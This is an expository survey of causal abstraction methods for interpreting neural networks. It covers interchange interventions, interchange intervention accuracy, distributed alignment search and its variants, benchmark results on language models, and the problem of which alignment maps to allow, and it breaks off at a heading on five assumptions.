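# Open problems in causal abstraction for interpreting neural networks

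## What it means for a simple causal model to describe a neural network

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular human-understandable computation. A researcher writes the computation as a small causal model, pairs its variables with parts of the network, changes those parts, and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. The theory comes from research on causal inference, which also asks when a coarse description of a system such as a gas, a brain or an election is true to its detailed workings. Applied to neural networks, the method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks.

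Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone can explain a neural network's output in terms of its weights and its activations (the numbers its units take on while it processes an input). Researchers can also measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. But they lack a shorter explanation in terms of concepts, and a standard for deciding whether such an explanation is faithful to the network or merely plausible.

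### Two models of one task

A causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule that computes each variable from others. In the models considered here, no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so one can run the model by starting from the inputs and working forward. An intervention overrides a variable's rule by setting the variable to a chosen value, and leaves every other rule in place. Giving the model an input also counts as an intervention, on variables that have no causes inside the model.

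The hierarchical equality task is a good example. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or both mismatch, and "no" if only one pair matches. Two circles followed by two squares get a "yes", as do a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build their account around this task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They note that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not, and some researchers have argued that solving it takes a symbolic architecture. So it matters how a network solves it.

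The obvious method is to compare the first two objects, compare the second two, and then compare the two results. As a causal model, this has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and C is 1 ("yes") if B1 equals B2. This is the high-level model, the simple description being tested. On the input (1,1,1,0), it gives B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. If an intervention holds B2 at 1, C becomes 1, and A3 and A4 no longer affect C.

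The low-level model is the detailed system that needs explaining. Here it is a tiny network that Geiger, Harding and Icard wired by hand, with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

```
first hidden layer     h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)     h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
                       h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)     h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

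second hidden layer    k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
                       k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
                       k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
                       k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

output                 y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive, so their sum is the size of the gap between x1 and x2. Likewise, h3 + h4 is the gap between x3 and x4. Units k1 and k2 together give the difference between the two gaps, and the last two terms of the output subtract 0.99 of each gap. If only one pair matches, a hundredth of the other pair's gap remains and the answer is "no". If neither pair matches, the subtraction outweighs the difference between the gaps and the output is 0. The last two terms must be negative, because with +0.99 the network would output 1.98 on (1,0,0,1), where both pairs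 mismatch, and wrongly answer "no". The formula that Geiger and colleagues give in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger network of the same design, which compares three shapes, also subtracts both gaps.

### Pairing the parts and swapping them

To compare the two models, one needs an alignment, which consists of a grouping of variables and a rule for translating their values. (This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human goals.) The grouping gives each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlaps. In the example, it matches x1 to x4 with A1 to A4, {h1, h2} with B1, {h3, h4} with B2, and y with C. The four units in the second hidden layer are unmapped variables, which the explanation treats as irrelevant detail. Under the translation rule, the inputs keep their values, B1 is 1 when h1 equals h2, B2 is 1 when h3 equals h4, and C is 1 when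 y is no greater than 0.

When the network runs on (1,1,1,1), both gaps are 0, so all eight hidden units and the output are 0. These values translate to B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1, which match the high-level model.

This kind of agreement is weak evidence of how the network solves the task, since any correct procedure would give the same answers. The interchange intervention is a sharper test that uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations in one group, then runs it on the base while replacing that group's activations with the recorded ones. The same operation on the high-level model gives the predicted output.

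Suppose the base input is (1,1,1,1), the source input is (0,0,0,1), and we swap the units that correspond to B2. On the source, h3 is 0 and h4 is 1. Putting these values into the base run makes the first hidden layer (0,0,0,1) and the second (0,1,0,1), so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". In the high-level model, B1 = 1 comes from the base and B2 = 0 from the source, so C = 0, which agrees with the network's output.

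The source gives a "no" by itself, so the swap might have only carried the source's answer across. Changing the base to (1,0,1,1) rules out that explanation, because the base and source each give a "no" on their own but the swap produces a "yes". The high-level model predicts this "yes" because B1 = 0 and B2 = 0 agree.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer | B1, B2, C |
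|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0,0,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,1,1,1) with h3, h4 from (0,0,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,0,1,1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1,0,1,1) with h3, h4 from (0,0,0,1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 |

### The consistency condition

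Behind these checks lies one equation. Write L for the low-level model, H for the high-level model, and Run(L, i) for the values that all the variables of L take when it runs under intervention i. Let τ be the function that translates a full set of low-level values into high-level values, and ω the function that translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. Then H describes L consistently if, for every intervention i in the permitted set,

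τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

The equation requires two procedures to give the same value for every high-level variable, not only the final answer. In one, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into high-level values. In the other, we translate the intervention first and run the high-level model under it. In the first swap above, i feeds the network (1,1,1,1) and sets h3 to 0 and h4 to 1, while ω(i) feeds the high-level model (1,1,1,1) and sets B2 to 0. Both procedures give B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0.

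*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced this condition and called it exact transformation. Its models include chance, so its equation sets two probability distributions equal, but the idea is the same. One of its examples is a heated volume of gas. A physicist could calculate how heating changes the motion of every molecule and then compute temperature and pressure from those motions, or could reason about temperature and pressure directly. If the two methods always agree, the coarser model of temperature and pressure is a legitimate causal model in its own right.

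They require ω to meet two conditions. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise the high-level model would describe the effects of manipulations that nobody could carry out. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues where ω does not preserve order, the equation holds throughout, yet leaving the low-level model alone corresponds to intervening on the high-level one.

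### Why exact transformation is too generous

Even with both requirements, the definition admits pairs of unrelated models. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives several examples. In the simplest, each of two unrelated models has only one possible background condition, and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, under a map that sends every state of one to the single state the other actually reaches. The equation holds because it has almost nothing to constrain. The equivalent for a neural network would be to test an explanation on one input with no swaps.

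A second case concerns the freedom to choose ω. In one model X2 copies X1, and in the other X1 and X2 are independent. The first model permits only interventions on X1, and the second permits only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", the two models match perfectly, although X1 causes X2 only in the first. In a third case, the supposedly high-level model contains an extra switch that is always on. The model can behave in any way when the switch is off, because no low-level state corresponds to that setting.

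Beckers and Halpern closed these gaps by adding requirements. They required the match to hold for every probability distribution over background conditions. They derived ω from τ, so that nobody can choose the pairing of interventions separately from the pairing of states. They also required every high-level state to have a low-level counterpart and, for what they call strong abstraction, every high-level intervention to have one too. Constructive abstraction further requires each high-level variable to depend on its own separate set of low-level variables, as in the worked example, and ignores any low-level variables left over. They expected this last notion to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic notion in the area and as particularly useful for AI models.

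The grouping also limits which low-level interventions have a high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model contains only each group's vote total. Forcing one voter to vote in favour does not set the group's total to a particular value, because the total still depends on the other 32 voters. Similarly, setting h4 while h3 runs as usual is a valid intervention on the small network, but it is not in general an intervention on B2.

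In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment breaks down into three steps: drop some variables, merge others into groups, and merge values that the high-level model does not distinguish. For the hand-built network, this means dropping the second hidden layer, merging the first layer into two pairs, and reducing each pair of numbers to "equal" or "unequal".

They also let translation rules leave some low-level values untranslated, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every value. The example depends on this relaxation. Suppose someone sets h3 and h4 both to 1, which no input does. The two are equal, so the rule for B2 gives "same". But the network uses their sum, 2, as the size of the gap. If the first pair matches, the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and answers "no", while the high-level model answers "yes". The abstraction therefore holds only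 if the rule is left undefined at such values. Interchange interventions on a whole group never produce such values, because everything they write into the group comes from a real run on some input.

### Networks that need a change of coordinates

The hand-built network fits its alignment neatly because its makers gave each comparison its own units. Training instead tends to spread each piece of information over many units and to make each unit represent parts of several pieces. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on hierarchical equality could not find any grouping of its units that made the three-comparison model a constructive abstraction. Rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal one.

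*Causal Abstraction* illustrates the effect of a rotation with a smaller model, which computes whether two bits, X1 and X2, are both 1. The model first rotates the axes by 20 degrees and stores the bits as two numbers, Y1 and Y2. The input (1,0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34), (0,1) becomes (0.34, 0.94), and (1,1) becomes (1.28, 0.60). The last step undoes the rotation and checks whether the two bits sum to 2. Y1 and Y2 together preserve both bits, but neither number represents X1 alone.

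Suppose a researcher takes (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source and carries over only the first bit. Both bits are then 1, so the output should be 1. Copying only Y1 gives (1.28, 0.94), a combination that no input produces, and the model outputs 0. If the researcher instead rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the activations become (1.28, 0.60) and the model outputs 1. A test on the raw units would therefore have rejected a description that is exactly right.

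An invertible change of coordinates of this kind is called an alignment map. Because it can be undone, the translated model describes the same system in different variables. A high-level model is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network as translated by some permitted alignment map. Some papers call this distributed abstraction. Alignment maps can be learned; for example, distributed alignment search learns a rotation by gradient descent.

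Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a definition under which a system implements a computation when the computation is an abstraction of the system under a permitted translation. They define the permitted translations relative to a class of maps, such as the linear ones, and leave the analyst to decide which class is suitable.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The equation either holds or fails, and for trained networks it usually fails somewhere. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output, once translated, matches the high-level model's output. This share is averaged over a distribution of interventions that the researcher chooses. IIA compares only final outputs, so it is a weaker test than the full equation.

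If each input value is 0 or 1, the small network has 16 possible inputs. That gives 256 pairs of base and source for a swap on B1, another 256 for a swap on B2, and 4,096 ways to swap both at once from two sources. The network's output matches the causal model's in every case, so IIA is 100%. They match because the answer depends only on whether each gap is zero, and swapping a whole pair of units copies the whole gap from the source to the base.

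Pairing B2 with h4 alone makes the alignment worse while leaving the network and the high-level model unchanged. Unit h4 is positive when x4 exceeds x3 but does not detect when x3 is larger. Of the 256 swaps, 176 still give the predicted answer, an IIA of about 69%, although the network still solves the task perfectly. The score depends on the alignment as well as the network and the high-level model, so a low score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong alignment.

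Ordinary accuracy on the task is a special case of IIA in which base and source are the same input, so the swaps change nothing. Swaps between different inputs can expose differences that ordinary testing misses. According to an introduction to the method from the Stanford AI Lab, networks can have perfect accuracy on a task and still fall short on IIA because they solve the task in a way that does not follow the high-level model.

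### Why a probe is not enough

An easier way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the presence of information and its use as separate conditions for saying that part of a system represents something.

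Adding one unit to the hand-built network shows the difference between them. The unit is in the second hidden layer, computes h3 + h4, and connects to the output with a weight of 0. A probe on the unit would predict with perfect accuracy whether the second pair matches, but swapping the unit's value would never change the network's output. Pairing the unit with B2 gives an IIA of 50%, the same as any unit with no effect on the output would get here, because half of all sources have the same value of B2 as the base.

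Probes are still useful because a large network has too many possible alignments to test them all. The Stanford AI Lab describes using probes to pick out promising alignments, then testing those with interchange interventions.

### The choices left to the analyst

This network is small enough that we can check every swap and be certain of the answer, but the result for a trained network depends on four choices.

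- The high-level model. A model that links the inputs straight to the answer, with nothing in between, fits any network that solves the task, and it explains nothing about how. A richer model says more and has more ways to fail.
- The alignment, including the alignment map. Too narrow a class of maps can hide a computation that is really there, as with the rotated bits. With no limit on the maps, according to a theorem that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, nearly any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it.
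- The interventions. The analyst decides which inputs to draw on, which groups to swap and whether activations may take values that no input produces.
- The score. IIA averages over final answers. One could instead compare intermediate variables, count the worst case, or weight some inputs more heavily, and in each case someone has to decide how close a match is close enough.

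## Finding the variables inside a large network

The small network in the previous section had eight hidden units, and the people who wired it knew what each one did. In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance where to look for a variable. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of activations for each token at every layer. A location is therefore a layer and a token position, and a variable may occupy only some directions within the vector there.

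*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which later work builds on. DAS takes a high-level model as given and learns a rotation of the network's activations so that swapping parts of the rotated activations between inputs changes the output as the high-level model predicts.

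### One training step

The researcher first chooses a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy, then searches for the best rotation using gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error.

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the vectors h_b and h_s at the chosen location.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R.
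3. In the rotated base vector, overwrite the k chosen coordinates with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level model and read off the answer it predicts.
6. Change R slightly, so that the network becomes more likely to give that answer.

The network's own weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

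h_new = R⁻¹ [ (I − P) R h_b + P R h_s ]

Here I is the identity matrix, and P is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. With several variables, each has its own coordinates and may have its own source. R is orthogonal, so it turns vectors without stretching them, and its inverse is its transpose.

The training loss is

Loss(R) = − Σ log p(y* | b, s, R),

summed over pairs of base b and source s. The answer y* is what the high-level model predicts after the swap, and p is the probability that the network gives to y* after the corresponding swap in rotated coordinates. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would not work as a loss, because it only counts right and wrong answers and a small turn of R usually changes none of them.

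The same paper has a variant of the previous section's network for two bits. The variant adds the two numbers from the 20-degree rotation and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose we look for the first bit along a single direction and try several angles. The table gives the sum minus 1.8 after the swap, so a positive number means "true".

| Angle of the swapped direction | Base (0,1), source (1,1): should be "true" | Base (0,0), source (1,1): should be "false" |
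|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | −1.20 |
| 10° | −0.06 | −0.86 |
| 20° | 0.08 | −0.52 |
| 45° | 0.08 | 0.08 |

At 0 degrees, which means swapping one neuron, the first pair gives the wrong answer. The answer is still wrong at 10 degrees, but the output has moved most of the way to the threshold, so the loss is lower. At 45 degrees, the first pair gives the right answer but the second does not, so training needs many pairs that test different combinations.

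### Why trying groups of neurons fails

Before DAS, researchers picked groups of neurons by hand or tried one group after another. The number of possible groups grows far too quickly to try them all. Choosing 16 neurons out of 32 gives about 600 million possibilities, and Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds on the same task. For 32 neurons out of the 768 in one vector of BERT, an early language model, they estimate that the full search would take 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

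Even an exhaustive search over neurons would fail if the variable lies along directions that combine several neurons, as with the rotated bits. Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with neuron-level alignments on a small network trained on the hierarchical equality task, using the high-level model with three comparisons. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, against a chance level of 50%. A search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%.

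Gradient descent solves both problems because it can turn the axes gradually in any direction, but researchers must still choose the location. In the same equality network, DAS fell to between 51% and 67% in the second layer and to about 50% in the third. Gradient descent can also get stuck at a rotation that no small change improves. Geiger and colleagues therefore started each search from three random rotations and reported the best result.

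A variable can also be misdescribed even when its score is perfect. In one experiment, BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second". A further search inside that subspace then split it into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore stored the identities of the two words, and the network had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the equality network found no such parts.

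### What makes the search expensive

"Scaling" the method to larger networks can refer to several different costs, and progress on one may leave the others where they were.

The number of candidate locations grows with the depth of the network and the length of the text. A model with 32 layers has 1,600 locations in a text of 50 tokens. Testing 13 subspace sizes at each location (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 coordinates) takes 20,800 searches, or 62,400 with three random starts each. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, report about an hour and a half per search on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, running all the searches for one variable would take a single GPU more than ten years.

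This count also assumes that the variable sits at a single token position. If it could be split between two positions in the same layer, there would be 39,200 pairs to search. If two variables could each be anywhere, there would be 2.56 million combinations of locations, but a researcher who can test each variable separately needs only 3,200 searches to find candidates for both.

Activation width affects the size of each search. A full rotation of a vector with d coordinates is a d by d matrix, so it has 16.8 million entries at a width of 4,096 and 205 million at 14,336, the width of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Those sizes are manageable, but rotating ten of the narrower vectors together would require a matrix with about 1.7 billion entries, which is too large at least for the hardware Wu and colleagues had. Learning only the directions to swap requires far fewer numbers,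 about half a million for 128 directions out of 4,096.

More variables also mean more combinations to test. A high-level model with two intermediate variables allows three kinds of swap (either one, or both), and one with ten allows 1,023. Each swapped variable can take its value from a different source input, so 1,000 inputs give a million base-source pairs when one variable is swapped and a billion triples when two are. Researchers test only a sample of these, and deciding how large it must be is part of the scoring problem.

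DAS also needs training pairs. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 for the equality task and up to 24,000 for BERT, and Wu and colleagues used 20,000. Templates make these pairs easy to produce when the task has simple rules, but each pair still requires running the network.

The last difficulty is the amount of human work required. For every behaviour, someone has to design a task, write at least one high-level model of it, and construct inputs on which rival models make different predictions. The network must also be good at the task, since otherwise there is no stable behaviour to explain. Wu and colleagues tried problems in mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several networks of the time, and mostly struggled to find any that the networks could do well. Today's networks can do far more, but a faster search still doesn't reduce the human work, and proposing high-level models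 automatically is a separate problem.

### Alpaca and the price task

Wu and colleagues removed the search over subspace sizes. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns where the block of swapped coordinates begins and ends. It replaces the zeros and ones in P with a soft mask, whose value for coordinate i is

mask(i) = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((c − i)/β).

The boundaries a and c are learned, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. While β is large, many coordinates mix base and source values. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, which sharpens the mask's edges, and at test time every mask value becomes exactly 0 or 1. Learning the boundaries reduces the 20,800 searches counted above to 1,600.

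Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% right. Wu and colleagues wrote four high-level models that each solve the task perfectly.

| High-level model | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
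|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

In an example for the first model, the base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. Both answers are "no". But the source amount is above its lower bound, so swapping that fact into the base should change the base answer to "yes". Such swaps worked about as often as Alpaca solved the task, which is good evidence for the boundary checks. The other two models beat a random rotation by only 10 to 12 points. The two boundary models are compatible because the first describes part of what the second describes.

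The flexibility of the search could have produced Alpaca's score, so Wu and colleagues ran several checks. An alignment learned on one price range scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on another. Alignments still scored 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False". On a LLaMA model with random weights, which cannot do the task, the search reached up to 69%, hardly better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. That alignment scored 0% on every check.

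In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the vector. The search over locations was still partly manual. It covered seven of the 32 layers and only the tokens from the first digit of the amount onwards. The experiments took about two weeks on 16 GPUs.

### Learning where to look

Researchers who choose token positions by hand have to guess where a model keeps information. They often assume, for example, that it keeps information about a person or city at the last token of the name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the positions. This network receives a plain-English description, such as "the country of a city", and can read the studied model's activations on a base prompt and a source prompt. It then pairs tokens across the two prompts and produces a 128-dimensional subspace in which to swap their activations. To make the subspace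 depend on the description, the network applies a newly calculated reflection to a fixed set of directions, which keeps them at right angles to each other.

They tested it on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Suppose the base prompt asks for Albert Einstein's field of study and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. Swapping "field of study" should change the answer from physics to chemistry, while swapping "birth year" should leave it at physics. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the attribute they target, the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two. The comparison method, MDAS, trains DAS on several attributes at once and always uses the last token of the name.

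| Method | Cause, cities | Iso, cities | Disentangle, all five entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one per entity type | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for all types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one per type | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one for all types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

The gains varied by type, and for Nobel laureates and occupations, the version with one network per type changed the targeted attribute no more often than MDAS did (55.4 against 56.0 for laureates, and 50.4 against 50.7 for occupations).

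If a concept sits at some location, as Sun and colleagues argue, then one should be able to read it and write it in the same place. Symmetric HyperDAS is trained to treat the two prompts alike. Without that constraint, HyperDAS usually read a city's attributes from the last token of the name and wrote them into the second-last. In late layers it often wrote into the punctuation of JSON-formatted prompts. With the constraint, a single network for all entity types scored 54.8, barely above the 50 or so that a swap with no effect would get. So part of the improvement came from finding places where an intervention works well, which need not be where the model itself keeps the concept.

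HyperDAS can read both prompts, so it could take a shortcut by swapping activations only when the question is about the targeted attribute. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base prompt that shows which attribute the question is about. They also penalised solutions that blend many tokens, because these fail once each base token has to match a single source token.

HyperDAS does not choose the layer. Sun and colleagues trained it on one layer at a time and got the best results around layer 15. In the example with 1,600 locations, that would leave 32 searches, one per layer. Each would take more computation than before, because an epoch of training took about 2.4 times as much computation with HyperDAS as with MDAS. However, HyperDAS needed less memory than MDAS for all 23 attributes in RAVEL together, 68 GB compared with 110 GB.

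### A shared test for search methods

Papers on finding variables used to choose their own tasks and scores, which made their methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with fixed tasks, fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding the variables of a given high-level model. (The other concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that matter most for a task.)

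For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first computes the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter there. To tell these two variables apart, the benchmark uses pairs in which both the position and the letters differ. Suppose the base has options A to D with the fourth right, and the source has options P to S with the second right. Swapping in the source's position should give B, the second letter in the base, while swapping in the source's answer letter should give Q. For addition, the variable is the carry. The sum 17 + 25 carries a 1 into the tens and 30 + 47 does not, so swapping in the second sum's carry should change the first sum's answer from 42 to 32.

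Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping the whole vector and with three ways of dividing the vector without reference to any high-level model: into single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), or the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and many researchers had hoped that those items would match meaningful concepts. DAS did best, and the autoencoder features did no better than neurons. DAS learns from the high-level model's predictions. The benchmark also used those predictions to select the best neurons, components or features, which makes the comparison fairer. The difference in results therefore comes from the directions available to each method.

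On the multiple-choice tasks, the baseline of swapping the whole vector succeeded in some layers, where only one of the two variables affected the answer. It did poorly on average because it always moves both variables. DAS separated them in many layers.

People still did much of the searching. On the multiple-choice tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried every layer but only two token positions, the last token and the letter of the correct choice. In a model with 32 layers, that leaves 64 locations to test instead of 1,600. For a task that involves completing sentences with the right name, they started from components that earlier research had identified in GPT-2 Small.

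### Pronouns in models of up to 72 billion parameters

Two studies from 2026 used Boundless DAS on newer models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They trained DAS only on the six models with up to 13 billion. They judged a full search infeasible for the larger models, so they swapped whole vectors instead. Their search for subspaces was therefore limited to models close to Alpaca's size, although it covered more models and a behaviour with several competing causes.

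Trinley and colleagues tested three mechanisms that models might use to choose a pronoun. The text describes a technician who goes by "they", then a customer who goes by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. Group binding links the technician to the stated pronoun and gives "they". Recency repeats the last pronoun and gives "she". Stereotype follows the occupation and, in most of the models, gives "he". The researchers trained DAS at every second layer. At the best layer for each mechanism, IIA ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for group binding, from 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and from 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. The whole project took about 150 GPU hours.

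These scores depended heavily on the choice of pairs. In Gemma 2 9B, group binding scored 1.00 in the search over layers, which used a mixture of examples, but 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52 on three sets of examples built to separate the mechanisms. In the mixture, two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, so a subspace for one can score well when tested for the other. In OLMo 2 13B, the group binding score rose from 0.62 in the layer search to between 0.66 and 0.89 on the three sets. A researcher who used only the layer search might have dropped a real candidate in OLMo and accepted a doubtful one in Gemma.

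Trinley and colleagues then applied the rotation learned for each mechanism to the examples designed to isolate the others. Recency was distinct from the other two mechanisms. In Gemma 2 9B, its rotation scored 0.99 on the recency examples, while the other two rotations scored 0.26 and 0.14. Group binding and stereotype overlapped, and the stereotype rotation scored higher than the group binding rotation on the group binding examples (0.70 against 0.51).

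Their headline figure is that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of behaviour. This figure measures how closely a weighted mixture of the three matches the probabilities a model gives to the pronouns, so it is not an IIA. Removing group binding from the mixture often made no difference. In OLMo 2 7B the match was 0.961 with or without it, although DAS had found a group binding subspace there with an IIA of 0.94. Intervening on a subspace can therefore change the model's answer even if the subspace adds little to a description of what the model does.

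### A search for the carry that failed

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in Olmo 3 7B as it worked through four-digit additions in writing. In 1234 + 1152 = 2386, nothing carries from the units to the tens. Swapping in the carry from a problem whose units digits are 8 and 8 should change the answer to 2396. Dalton built pairs of problems in which the swap should change exactly one digit, and counted a success only if the whole answer matched the prediction.

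The search covered four of the model's 32 layers and two points in the written working, with three random starts for the most promising combination of layer and point. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap succeeded for one pair (1.6%) at an early stage of the model's training and for eight pairs (12.5%) in the finished model.

These figures are not comparable with Alpaca's, because a swap with no effect scores about 50% on Alpaca's yes-or-no question but zero in Dalton's test, where the predicted answer always differs from the original. Even so, a swap that scores 12.5% is far from controlling the carry.

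The model may still have a carry variable that the search missed. Wu and colleagues had already warned that a search can miss variables stored in a strongly non-linear way and can only test the high-level models that someone thought of. Dalton leaves open whether the location, the optimisation, the form of the representation or the assumed carry variable was at fault. The details of the experiment make some of these explanations more plausible than others.

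Poor optimisation is a serious possibility. Dalton had 1,024 training pairs for a rotation of 4,096 coordinates, a twentieth of what Wu and colleagues used at the same width. Success was also low on the pairs used for tuning, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so unusual test pairs do not explain the low success. The selected subspaces took up about half the vector, compared with 5–10% for Alpaca's variables, so the search may never have settled on anything specific. A high score on the training pairs would suggest too little data, while a low one would suggest that the optimiser got stuck or that there was nothing to find at that location.

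The swaps may also have been in the wrong place. Dalton trained probes to predict the incoming carry. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71–74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, they were right only 57% and 61% of the time. The swaps took place within the working, where the carry may already have been hard to read out linearly. The model can also attend to the digits it has already read and written, so it could recompute the carry after a swap at one position.

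Another of Dalton's experiments bears on whether a rotation was too weak a map. It replaced the whole vectors of eight neighbouring tokens at layer 27, just before the model calculated the digit in question. Swapping every coordinate gives the same result under any invertible map, so a richer one could not have improved it. The swap never produced the full predicted answer, and it made the predicted digit more likely than the original one in only 42% of cases. The other digits were unchanged in 92% of cases, so the swap was not simply destructive. The more likely explanations for the failure at that location are that the carry is elsewhere or that the model does not keep it as a separate value that later steps reuse.

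That reasoning does not extend to layer 7, where Dalton's DAS search ended up, because swapping the whole vector there would be a different experiment. A positive control would help separate the explanations. One could train a network of similar size to compute a carry at a known location, then run the same search on it with the same number of pairs. Mueller and colleagues did something similar by training a model to implement a known circuit and checking how much of it each method recovered. If the search found the planted carry, that would be stronger evidence that the failure on Olmo comes from Olmo rather than from the search.

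A control of this kind would only show that the search can find a carry stored along linear directions. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods allowing non-linear maps beat earlier results on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark by a substantial margin. A rotation can therefore miss variables that a more flexible map finds.

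## Which translations between network and model should be allowed

DAS considers only rotations. Non-linear maps have scored higher on a shared benchmark, but if researchers can choose any invertible map, the test can hardly fail. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that with no limit on the alignment map, every high-level model that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. A perfect score would then give no information about how the network solves the task.

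The theorem covers the kind of test researchers run in practice, where every swapped-in value comes from running the network on some input, possibly with swaps made in that run itself.

### The five assumptions

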